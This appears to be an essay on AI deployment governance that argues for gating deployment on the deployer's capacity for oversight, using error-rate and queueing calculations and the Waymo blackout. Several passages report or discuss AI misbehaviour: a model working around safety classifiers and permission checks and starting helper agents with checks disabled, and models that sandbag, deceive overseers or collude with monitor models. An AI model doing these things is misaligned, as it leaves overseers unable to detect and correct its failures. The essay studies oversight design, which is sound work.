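# Making AI deployment depend on the deployer's capacity for oversight

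## What deployment decisions test now, and what they leave out

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone do great harm. When the results are worrying, they add protections or hold the model back. Under one proposal in AI governance, permission to deploy an AI system would also depend on whether the organisation using it, such as a hospital or bank, can notice when the system goes wrong, deal with the consequences and remove the system. The proposal rests on the claim that the same model may be safe to release to one organisation but not to another.

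A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, mentions Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's program code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. In this example, the *model* is Mythos 5.1, the trained AI before anyone builds it into a product. The *AI system* is the model together with the scanning software, instructions, data and tools around it. The *developer* (called the "provider" in EU law) is Anthropic, the organisation that builds and supplies the AI, and the *deployer* is a firm that runs the scanner on its own code. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is when its engineers work with Claude.

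Suppose a clinic group uses an AI agent, a system that acts without waiting for approval of each step, to answer 10,000 patient messages a day. The agent normally makes a serious error, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait for a routine appointment, in 1 of 5,000 answers, or two a day. Then a fault, perhaps caused by an update that cut the agent off from patients' medication lists, raises the rate to 1 in 500, or twenty a day. If the group needs two days to end the harm, its patients receive about 40 seriously wrong answers. If a second group with the same agent and the same fault needs three weeks, its patients receive about 420.

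Both groups use the same model, but they differ in *time to containment*, the time from the start of a fault until it stops causing harm. This is the total time taken to detect the fault, decide what to do and restore a safe way of working. Two days and three weeks are assumptions, and it would take evidence to show whether real organisations differ that much. If they do, a test of the model alone cannot detect the difference.

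### How a capability gate works

Most current release decisions follow a *capability gate*, a rule that makes deployment depend on what tests show the model can do and on the developer's safeguards. Developers write these rules into frontier safety policies, which are largely voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

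The developer first sets a threshold, a level of ability at which the model would make some severe harm markedly easier. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then tests the model against the threshold. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, since a model that refuses a question or answers it badly will look weaker than it is; seven policies address this. If the model reaches the threshold or comes close, the developer applies a set of safeguards. Some safeguards make misuse harder, and all twelve policies include these. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Nine policies contain conditions under which the company would stop a deployment because the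 safeguards were not ready. Under OpenAI's rule, which is typical, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

Regulators also focus largely on model capabilities. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and may also use other measures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

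### Two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons show how much judgement the procedure involves. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, called CB-1 in the system cards, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

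Anthropic relied mostly on automated tasks to test whether Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, had passed the lower threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did poorly on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, but Anthropic doubts that this test measures real-world success and plans to retire it. The company concluded that the model may well be past CB-1 and treats it as though it is.

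The higher threshold is harder to test, because nobody has a scale for measuring whether a model "replaces a world-leading specialist". Anthropic asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2. In another exercise, five teams, each with a PhD biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Taken alone, that result suggests that the model makes up for missing expertise. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it tended to make mistakes that only an expert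 would catch.

The verdict on the lower threshold led Anthropic to adopt safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), limits on who may be exempt from the screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also restricted some advanced biology work, which the CB-1 verdict alone did not require.

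Three weeks later the company released Claude Opus 5.5 with the same two verdicts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that outside organisations, including METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before release.

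Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic placed it below CB-2 as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the new results. Graders estimated that the test teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects, fairly, that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He is also not convinced that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it matters. When a threshold is defined in words and assessed through a portfolio of tests and a panel of experts, someone still has to judge whether the results meet it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive makes that judgement together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying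 out the policy.

The developer can also change its own deployment criteria. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Since the third version of its policy took effect in February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if competitors do not.

### Facts about the recipient

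Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 is the same whether the model goes to the clinic group that contains a fault in two days or to the one that takes three weeks. Other companies' policies also leave out the deployer's capacity for oversight. *Common Elements* sorts the contents of the twelve policies under nine headings, from thresholds and weight security to accountability and updating the policy itself, and all nine concern the model or its developer. None covers who at the clinic reads the agent's answers, whether the night nurse may switch it off without calling a manager, how long switching it off would take, or who would answer 10,000 messages the next morning if the group had let its telephone staff go. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, find the same gap in responsible-AI frameworks, which mostly assess models, datasets and developers' processes.

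Capability gates leave out the recipient's diligence for a good reason. They are meant to stop people who would misuse a model or steal it, and diligence is no help there because the recipient may be the attacker. Once someone has instructions for a weapon, no clinic's rollback plan can recover them. The clinic's own errors happen when well-meaning staff use a permitted system for its intended purpose and something goes wrong.

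In one respect, release decisions already vary with the recipient. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are more permissive. So at least one developer already accepts that a model can be fit for one recipient and not for another. But this restricted access is mainly a defence against misuse, and the published descriptions focus on who the applicants are and what they want the model for. The developer still does most of the monitoring. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that by default customers must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

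Anthropic comes closer to the clinic's problem when it deploys its own models. One threshold in its policy covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisation using them. The threshold depends on the system's abilities, how heavily people rely on it, and how much access it has to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to matter mostly inside AI companies for now, and later perhaps in government. Its response includes reporting on its own monitoring and, as models come to automate AI research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work. In monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic evidently thinks that a deployer's monitoring affects the risk, since it monitors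 its own deployment this closely, but its thresholds include no comparable test for a customer.

### Oversight capacity

The proposal would supply that test through a *capacity gate*, a rule that lets deployment depend on what the deployer can detect, stop and repair. The gate measures the deployer's *oversight capacity*, meaning the staff, tools, authority and rehearsed procedures an organisation uses to monitor a system, respond to incidents and roll the system back. Monitoring means looking for signs of failure while the system is in use. Incident response runs from the first report of trouble to a decision and help for the people affected. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier version or to a way of working without the AI. A clinic group may be good at one of these and very bad at another. If it spots a fault within an hour but has no staff available to answer messages by hand, it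 must either keep running the faulty service or suspend it.

Lawmakers have used the word "oversight" loosely. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes it from control. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them and create incentives to avoid future ones. For example, requiring a nurse to approve every message before it goes out is control, while having the nurse read a selection of yesterday's messages is oversight.

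Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that oversight and control are sometimes hard to separate. They count an alarm that alerts staff to unusual behaviour as oversight, but whoever answers the alarm needs some means of control, and they conclude that oversight can prevent harm only when combined with control. Similarly, the decision to roll back a system comes out of oversight, but it can be carried out only if someone has already installed an off switch and kept the old version. The distinction also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as an automated process under oversight, or as a single larger system with control built in.

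The distinction shows how an organisation could pass a badly designed capacity gate. An employee who clicks "approve" all day would satisfy a rule that demanded "a human in the loop". Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to confirm a decision already made gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight. Real oversight, they say, requires people who understand the system well enough to detect its failures. A staff list is therefore poor evidence of capacity, and so is a log that nobody could use to reconstruct what went wrong.

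### Two versions of the proposal

The stronger version of the proposal replaces capability evaluation with evidence of the deployer's capacity for oversight. A deployer that can show it catches and reverses faults quickly may use the system, regardless of what tests of the model would have found. One advantage is that this avoids thresholds as hard to pin down as CB-2. But a deployer needs some idea of what a model can do to know how much capacity is enough, and no amount may be enough for irreversible harms.

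The weaker version adds the deployer's capacity for oversight to the existing checks. The developer still tests the model and applies its safeguards, and the deployer's capacity then determines whether that organisation may use the system, and how widely. Legara and colleagues offer their readiness framework as a complement to model evaluation. Defenders of this version must show that the second check would catch enough failures missed by the first to justify adding it, but they need not explain how to do without capability tests.

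Both versions would turn away the clinic group that needs three weeks, or limit what it may do with the agent, even if the model had passed every test. Today's capability gates would let that group through. The two versions differ on whether the two-day group could use an untested model.

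## Whether risk lies in the model or in the organisation running it

Making deployment depend on oversight capacity is worthwhile only if much of an AI system's risk comes from the organisation running it. If nearly all of the risk comes from the model, better tests of the model would protect patients more than any inspection of a clinic. Two essays from spring 2024 frame the disagreement as one over whether safety is a property of models at all.

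### Safety as a model property

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts with phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. A language model can write a persuasive phishing email tailored to its target, but the text itself is an ordinary email, such as a reminder about a deadline with a link to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. The model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would make it useless to honest marketing staff as well.

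Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm often depends on who will use it and for what, which an attacker can hide from the model. More careful training cannot supply this information, so a model that has to judge for itself will let some harmful requests through and refuse some innocent ones. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They also want testers to stop asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes, and to look for early signs of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think third parties should lead this work, because a developer that finds a misuse it cannot prevent would have to release the model knowing about it.

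The essay's argument is narrower than its title, because it is mostly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents. They make an exception for people who rely too much on flawed models for medical advice, where they agree that it makes sense to study the model. The clinic group's patients are close to this case, so the case for a capacity gate at the clinic needs other support. The essay's example of biological weapons has also aged. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could answer worries about these weapons by pointing out that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its new models as able to give significant help to people with basic training.

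Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. Finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements that exclude either option unhelpful. This changes the question from where safety resides to where to put the effort, which is easier to answer case by case.

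Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of this than their title suggests. They agree that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images of adults as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check whether the person shown has consented. They now say that a developer may still reasonably refuse all such images because it gives up little, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. This is O'Keefe's approach in practice, and the two sides differ mainly over whether to address risk first in the model or in the organisation running it.

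Later papers mostly combine the two. *Position* (2026) divides controls on a model's capabilities into those on its training data, on the model itself and on the system around it, and recommends using them together because each alone fails in its own way. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) holds that safeguards in the model are necessary but not sufficient. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further, claiming that model-level safety "will always fail" because a missing override, missing logs and harm to third parties are not properties of models. The observation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a missing override does damage only when the system goes wrong, and how often that happens depends partly on the model.

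### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have a longer record of dealing with accidents, and they start from the setting in which a system will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this traditional practice "downstream" and use "upstream" for assessing a general model's capabilities and safeguards before anyone has settled on a use. They give the example of a humanoid robot that, in a care home, may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its engineers limit the force it can apply and check its control software very carefully. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work and restore it from a safe distance. Testing the robot alone would not show which controls each setting needs.

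Downstream analysis begins with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. Engineers trace the hazard back to the faults that could cause it and add controls so that no single fault can cause it alone. At the clinic, one hazard is the agent telling a stroke patient to wait, and one of its causes is an update that cuts the agent off from the medication lists. Someone who knew only the model could not have traced the hazard to that cause, because the lists and the update belong to the system around the model.

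Engineers sometimes assess a component separately from its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. An electric car may have motors on each wheel or on one axle, and analysing every possible arrangement takes more work than analysing the one the manufacturer will build. A general-purpose model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor can be installed.

Developers' tests can still reveal what the clinic could not discover for itself, namely the general ways a model goes wrong, such as when conditions differ from those in its training. Downstream analysts can then work out what each kind of failure would do in their own setting. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines around it, a failure whose effects reach far beyond the engine. They think AI researchers and safety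 engineers will have to work together to identify such risks in particular applications.

A capacity gate has to distinguish between organisations in the same setting, such as two hospitals. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, observes that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform that has little capacity to oversee the tool it bought. It is hard to say how much such organisations differ in practice. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, not all organisations that deploy AI have effective safety measures for the whole system, and audits of organisations are uncommon. The result of a single inspection would also not stay valid for long. *When Openness Fails* (2025), drawing on system safety research, warns that a system can start out safe and drift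 into a riskier state.

### Counting the errors from one fault

A short calculation shows how much the organisation can matter. Suppose a system handles *V* cases a day and makes a serious error in a share *r* of them when it works normally. During a fault the share rises to *f*. The system would have made *V × r* errors a day anyway, so the fault adds *V × (f − r)*. If the fault lasts *T* days, and staff catch a share *c* of the errors before they take effect, the harm that the fault adds is:

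excess serious errors = *V × (f − r) × T × (1 − c)*

The clinic group's agent answers 10,000 messages a day, and its rate of serious errors rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. The fault therefore adds 10,000 × (1/500 − 1/5,000) = 18 serious errors a day. If nobody checks answers before they go out, *c* is zero and the totals depend on how long the fault takes to contain.

| Time to containment | Excess serious errors | If the excess error rate were half as high |
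|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 days | 36 | 18 |
| 20 days | 360 | 180 |

The slowest group suffers 80 times as many excess errors as the fastest. Halving the excess error rate would halve each group's total, and the slowest group would need a rate 80 times lower to match the fastest. The formula multiplies containment time by the excess error rate, so neither is inherently more important. Time matters more here because the example assumes that it varies 80-fold between organisations. If real clinics differed only twofold, there would be little difference between them for a capacity gate to select on.

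The factors also affect one another. If staff notice a fault only after a certain number of complaints, a fault that is half as frequent takes about twice as long to notice, so the number of errors before detection hardly changes. Growing use can also hide an improvement in safety, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates harm per use from the amount of use. In its case study of self-harm and conversational AI, total harm was rising even though the systems were becoming safer per use, because use was growing faster than harm per use was falling.

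The formula covers one fault. Estimating harm over a year also requires knowing how often faults occur, which the developer strongly influences through the quality of its updates. Google Cloud recommends a similar analysis to engineers who run online services, in which they estimate the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it, the time between failures and the effect on users.

Medical laboratories routinely make a calculation of this kind. A blood analyser can drift out of adjustment, so staff regularly run a control sample whose true value they know. *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review, reports that for a long time they did this by rule of thumb, once a day or once a shift. In 2008 Curt Parvin introduced a model that ties the interval between these checks to the number of patients at risk. Laboratories that use it aim to release, on average, fewer than one unreliable result before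 they detect a fault.

*Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 35 tests at a Barcelona hospital. For the most reliable tests, the laboratory could use simple checks and run 250 to 333 patient samples between controls. For the least reliable, no check at the start of the day would have caught errors with the required 90% probability, and the only remedy was to improve the test itself. Presumably, more checking cannot make up for a poor enough AI model either.

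The laboratories' standard would be hard for the clinic group to meet. Eighteen excess errors a day is one every 80 minutes, so the group would have to contain the fault faster than that. Laboratories have the advantage of knowing the right answer for each control sample. In the Barcelona scheme, they also hold back patients' results until the next control has passed, so they can catch many errors before a doctor acts on them, whereas the clinic's agent sends its answers at once. Even in the laboratory, the method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that the equipment performs consistently, and Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold.

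### Where quick containment does not help

The formula gives every serious error the same weight and assumes that somebody can stop the next one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a version that relaxes both assumptions, modelled on how banks estimate loan losses. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or money within its reach. A recovery term reduces the severity. This term is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the damage, so it is zero if nobody can repair the damage, however good the detection. A deployer that detects 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair half of those recovers 45% of the harm.

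In the extreme case, a single error causes an irreversible catastrophe. If a model produces a working plan for a pathogen, that one error may do all the damage, and an organisation that contains the fault in 6 hours is hardly better off than one that takes 20 days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its capability thresholds for dangers of this type. Among other criteria, it requires that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" and severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

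A supporter of capacity gates could rightly point out that the clinic's errors can be irreversible too, since a patient who waits too long after a stroke may never recover. But health services already accept a low rate of such errors, and the gate is meant to keep that rate low. When even one event would be too many, the decision to allow deployment has to be based on the model's capability.

A capacity gate also fails when weights are stolen, because there is no deployer to examine. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, train away its refusals and pass it on, while the original deployer can shut down only its own copy. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the same control by choice. Sophie reports in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a newsletter essay on biological risk, that the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western companies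 increasingly keep their strongest models closed. A regulator could still apply a capacity gate to a hospital that downloads an open model, but that would not restrain anyone else who downloads it.

For open models, Narayanan and Kapoor would count only the marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. In 2024, they and their colleagues judged this risk to be low for the automated discovery of software weaknesses and substantial for intimate images made without consent, but the models they considered were much weaker than today's. The method is sound, but it still requires a capability gate, because someone has to test what the new model adds.

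Some deployers intend harm, and a well-run fraud ring might easily pass a capacity gate. It wants the fraud to work, so it would watch its agent closely, repair failures fast and keep an older version ready. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes dealing with such users by verifying who they are, through their institution or through identity checks like those that banks carry out. The model would then answer a risky question from a verified laboratory and refuse the same question from an unverified user. Verification supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor complained was missing, and it is harder to fake than a story typed into the conversation. Like a capacity gate, it examines the recipient, but it checks identity and purpose rather than capacity for oversight, so an honest clinic with nobody on duty at night would pass.

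Harm to outsiders can go on for a long time because nobody at the deployer is looking for it. Suppose the clinic's agent starts sending patients with minor complaints to the nearest emergency department. The clinic sees short queues and satisfied patients, while the hospital next door fills up. Time to containment then depends on how quickly the hospital works out the cause and persuades the clinic to act. The deployer has little reason to look for harm to its neighbours, but a regulator could require it to do so or give that job to someone else. If nobody will monitor these effects, the remaining protection is to limit what the system can do.

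A gate applied to one deployer at a time can also miss the total number of errors. If 100 clinic groups receive the same faulty update and each contains it within 6 hours, they make 450 excess errors between them, more than the single group that took 20 days. Engineers call it a common mode failure when many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a design. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators watch for failures across whole sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport going down together, and leave narrower faults to each industry's regulators.

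The hardest case is a model that hides its faults. If an agent behaved well whenever it recognised a check, the clinic's reviewers would find 1 serious error in 5,000 while the rate for other patients was 1 in 500, and the fault could continue indefinitely. OpenAI's framework lists two relevant abilities. One is "sandbagging", or performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, and the other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or colluding with the AI models that monitor it. Sandbagging also weakens capability tests. OpenAI responds by looking for tests that overcome it, or else by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. McDermid and colleagues doubt that a second AI model would be a reliable guard, because both could fail in the same way unless the guard is a different model trained on different data.

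A deployer can partly protect itself by tracking outcomes that the model does not record itself, such as hospital admissions among the patients it advised, but this data arrives late. It helps more to know beforehand whether the model can deceive its overseers. Google DeepMind has written a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that a model lacks the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the counter-argument that test results describe the model at one moment and do not show that the organisation will maintain its oversight or resist commercial pressure to weaken it. The organisation therefore matters even when the risk is deception by the model, but its diligence cannot replace a test of whether the model can deceive it.

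### When a better model is worth using less

So far the model's ability and the organisation's controls have been separate quantities. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, links them in an economic model of a firm that fears break-ins. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, written α, and how much to spend on security, *d*. It takes three other quantities as given. The capability of the AI is θ, and the firm's readiness to profit from it, through reorganised work for example, is μ. The last, λ, measures how bad a break-in would be, and it depends on controls that take years to build: which data the AI can reach, what permissions it holds and how far an intruder could spread. The firm's profit is:

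(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*

The first term is the gain in productivity, and the second is the cost of coordination, which rises as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss from break-ins, calculated as the chance of one multiplied by the damage, and the last is the security budget. The main results depend on damage rising with the system's capability, θ. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access and more authority before their controls have caught up, not that a more capable system is more destructive in itself.

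When λθ is above 1, the firm profits from spending on security, and its most profitable level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). A more capable AI system has a higher θ, which raises both the first term and the term being subtracted. While θ is below λ, the subtracted term grows faster, so the firm wants to deploy less as the system improves. Once θ exceeds λ, further improvement raises deployment again. If λ is 1 or lower, a better system never reduces deployment.

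Choi illustrates the result with μ set at 2 and values of λ scaled to IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in each industry. Healthcare, where breaches cost most, gets a λ of 2. Its best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as θ rises from 0.5 to 2, and recovers only to 1.68 when θ reaches 5. Retail, with a λ of 0.71, rises from 2.15 to 4.23 over the same range without a dip. These index numbers show the shape of the result and are not estimates of what hospitals or shops do.

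In this model, firms in dangerous settings limit deployment to protect themselves, but they count only their own losses. When Choi adds the damage to customers and partners, the best level of deployment for society is lower than the one the firm would choose. In the healthcare illustration, it drops to zero if a regulator can limit deployment but cannot influence security. Choi therefore treats caps on deployment as a fallback and prefers to pair wider permission with conditions such as restricted access, plans for containing incidents and logs of what each system may do, an approach close to a capacity gate. Choi's distinction between λ and *d* also suggests that such a gate should cover how far an intruder could move through a firm's data as well as the firm's monitoring budget, since a firm can raise that budget and still leave all its data exposed to an intruder.

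Choi acknowledges the model's limits. It covers only firms that give more capable AI more access, and no dataset yet records whether firms behave this way. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but this does not show that the excess grows with capability. A firm that confines each system to the data it needs would avoid the paradox. The model covers a single period, with attackers who do not adapt, no competitors and no AI that helps with defence, and it represents all of a firm's uses of AI with one number. It also concerns break-ins, so it applies to the clinic's wrong answers only by analogy. Choi's model gives a coherent reason why a stronger AI model could suit a weak organisation less, but it does not establish how often this happens.

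### Risks that a capacity gate can sort

A capacity gate gives a regulator useful information about faults that show up as many separate errors, which are serious but tolerable in small numbers. The deployer must be able to notice the errors while they are few, and must have both the will and the power to stop them. The clinic's messages fit this description. So does a bank's agent that wrongly freezes customers' accounts, since the customers will complain within hours and the bank can restore their access.

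A small change in the task can take the same clinic outside this class. Suppose its agent also schedules follow-up scans for cancer patients, and a fault makes the intervals too long. The harm might take years to appear. Being able to switch off the agent within 6 hours of an alarm would help little, because no alarm would sound until thousands of patients had missed their scans. The gate could still test whether the clinic compares the agent's schedules with medical guidelines every week, since that comparison would reveal the fault. If the clinic had no such check, its record with messages would be no evidence that it was fit to schedule scans.

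Sorting risks in this way requires some knowledge of the model. Before a regulator relies on a clinic's ability to contain a fault, somebody has to establish that the model cannot cause a catastrophe with a single answer and is not hiding its errors. Under the stronger version of the proposal, which would drop capability tests, there would be no way to find this out.

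## How much monitoring a given number of staff can supply

The number of errors a fault adds depends on how soon staff notice it and how many wrong answers they catch before patients act on them. Both depend on how many people are watching and how much each can review. A clinic group might tell a regulator that five nurses oversee its agent at all hours. Whether five is enough depends on how often the agent needs their attention, and engineers have known how to calculate this since the early days of the telephone.

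### Reviewers and waiting times

Suppose the agent refers a message to a nurse whenever it is unsure of the answer. It refers 60 messages an hour (the *arrival rate*, *a*), about one in seven if patients write evenly round the clock. A nurse takes 4 minutes, or 1/15 of an hour, over each (the *handling time*, *h*). The workload is *L* = *a × h* = 4, so the referrals keep four people busy on average. With *n* reviewers on duty, each is busy for a share *L/n* of the time, which engineers call *utilisation*, so each of five nurses would be busy 80% of the time.

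It might seem that one of the five would always be free, but referrals come irregularly. Some minutes bring none and others bring three or four. In 1917 Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published a formula for how long callers would wait for an operator. Engineers now call it Erlang C, and it works as well for nurses:

*W* = (*L*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *L*)

chance of having to wait = *W* / (1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *W*)

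mean wait = chance of having to wait × *h* / (*n* − *L*)

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For five nurses, *W* is 42.7 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 34.3, so 55% of referrals have to wait. The mean wait is 0.55 × 4 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes.

| Nurses on duty | Utilisation | Referrals that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | nearly all | grows without limit |
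| 5 | 80% | 55% | 2.2 minutes |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 0.6 minutes |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 0.2 minutes |

The sixth nurse cuts the wait by about three-quarters, while the seventh saves only about another 23 seconds. Cutting from five nurses to four has a much worse effect. Five nurses are idle for a fifth of their shift, and this spare time keeps the wait short by letting them catch up after busy spells. A manager might see it as waste and cut one nurse, since four could handle the average workload. But those four would have no spare time, so the queue would tend to lengthen from one busy spell to the next.

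Suppose news of a drug recall prompts patients to write in, and referrals double to 120 an hour. Five nurses can clear 75 an hour, so the backlog grows by 45 an hour. After two hours, 90 messages are waiting, and a patient who writes in then will wait 72 minutes. Even if referrals immediately drop back to 60 an hour, the nurses reduce the backlog by only 15 an hour. They need six more hours to clear it, so a two-hour surge causes delays for eight hours.

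Ten nurses handling the doubled load would be busy 80% of the time, like the original five, but the mean wait would be 0.8 minutes instead of 2.2, because a larger team is less likely to have everyone busy at once. Large deployers therefore need fewer reviewers per case than small ones to respond equally fast.

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any request, and that handling times follow a particular probability distribution. No clinic meets these conditions exactly. Independence matters most for safety. When patients write for unrelated reasons, busy and quiet spells partly cancel out, so a large team barely notices them. This doesn't happen when a recall, a power cut or a bad update prompts many requests at once.

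### The San Francisco blackout

This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it may go and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and had not yet refined them for its current scale.

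Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two regulators of driverless taxis. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars were able to handle the outages. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed where they were at junctions, adding to the jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or recall them to their depots.

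Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, is counting stops rather than cars when it describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as having stalled. Waymo says some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to come and move the car.

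The delays soon affected people other than the taxis' passengers. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. An ambulance crew sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked Grant Avenue as a fire crew tried to reach a burning building. Stalled cars held up public transport in seven incidents, one of them for 41 minutes. The city cautions that its records cannot fully separate the disruption the cars caused from what the blackout would have caused anyway. One of the three incidents that hindered firefighters or ambulances also happened well before the backlog, at about 2:20 p.m., when the first crew at the burning substation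 had to take time to move a Waymo out of the way.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also developed a queue. City dispatchers called it 31 times while handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had called the same line five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to step in then too.

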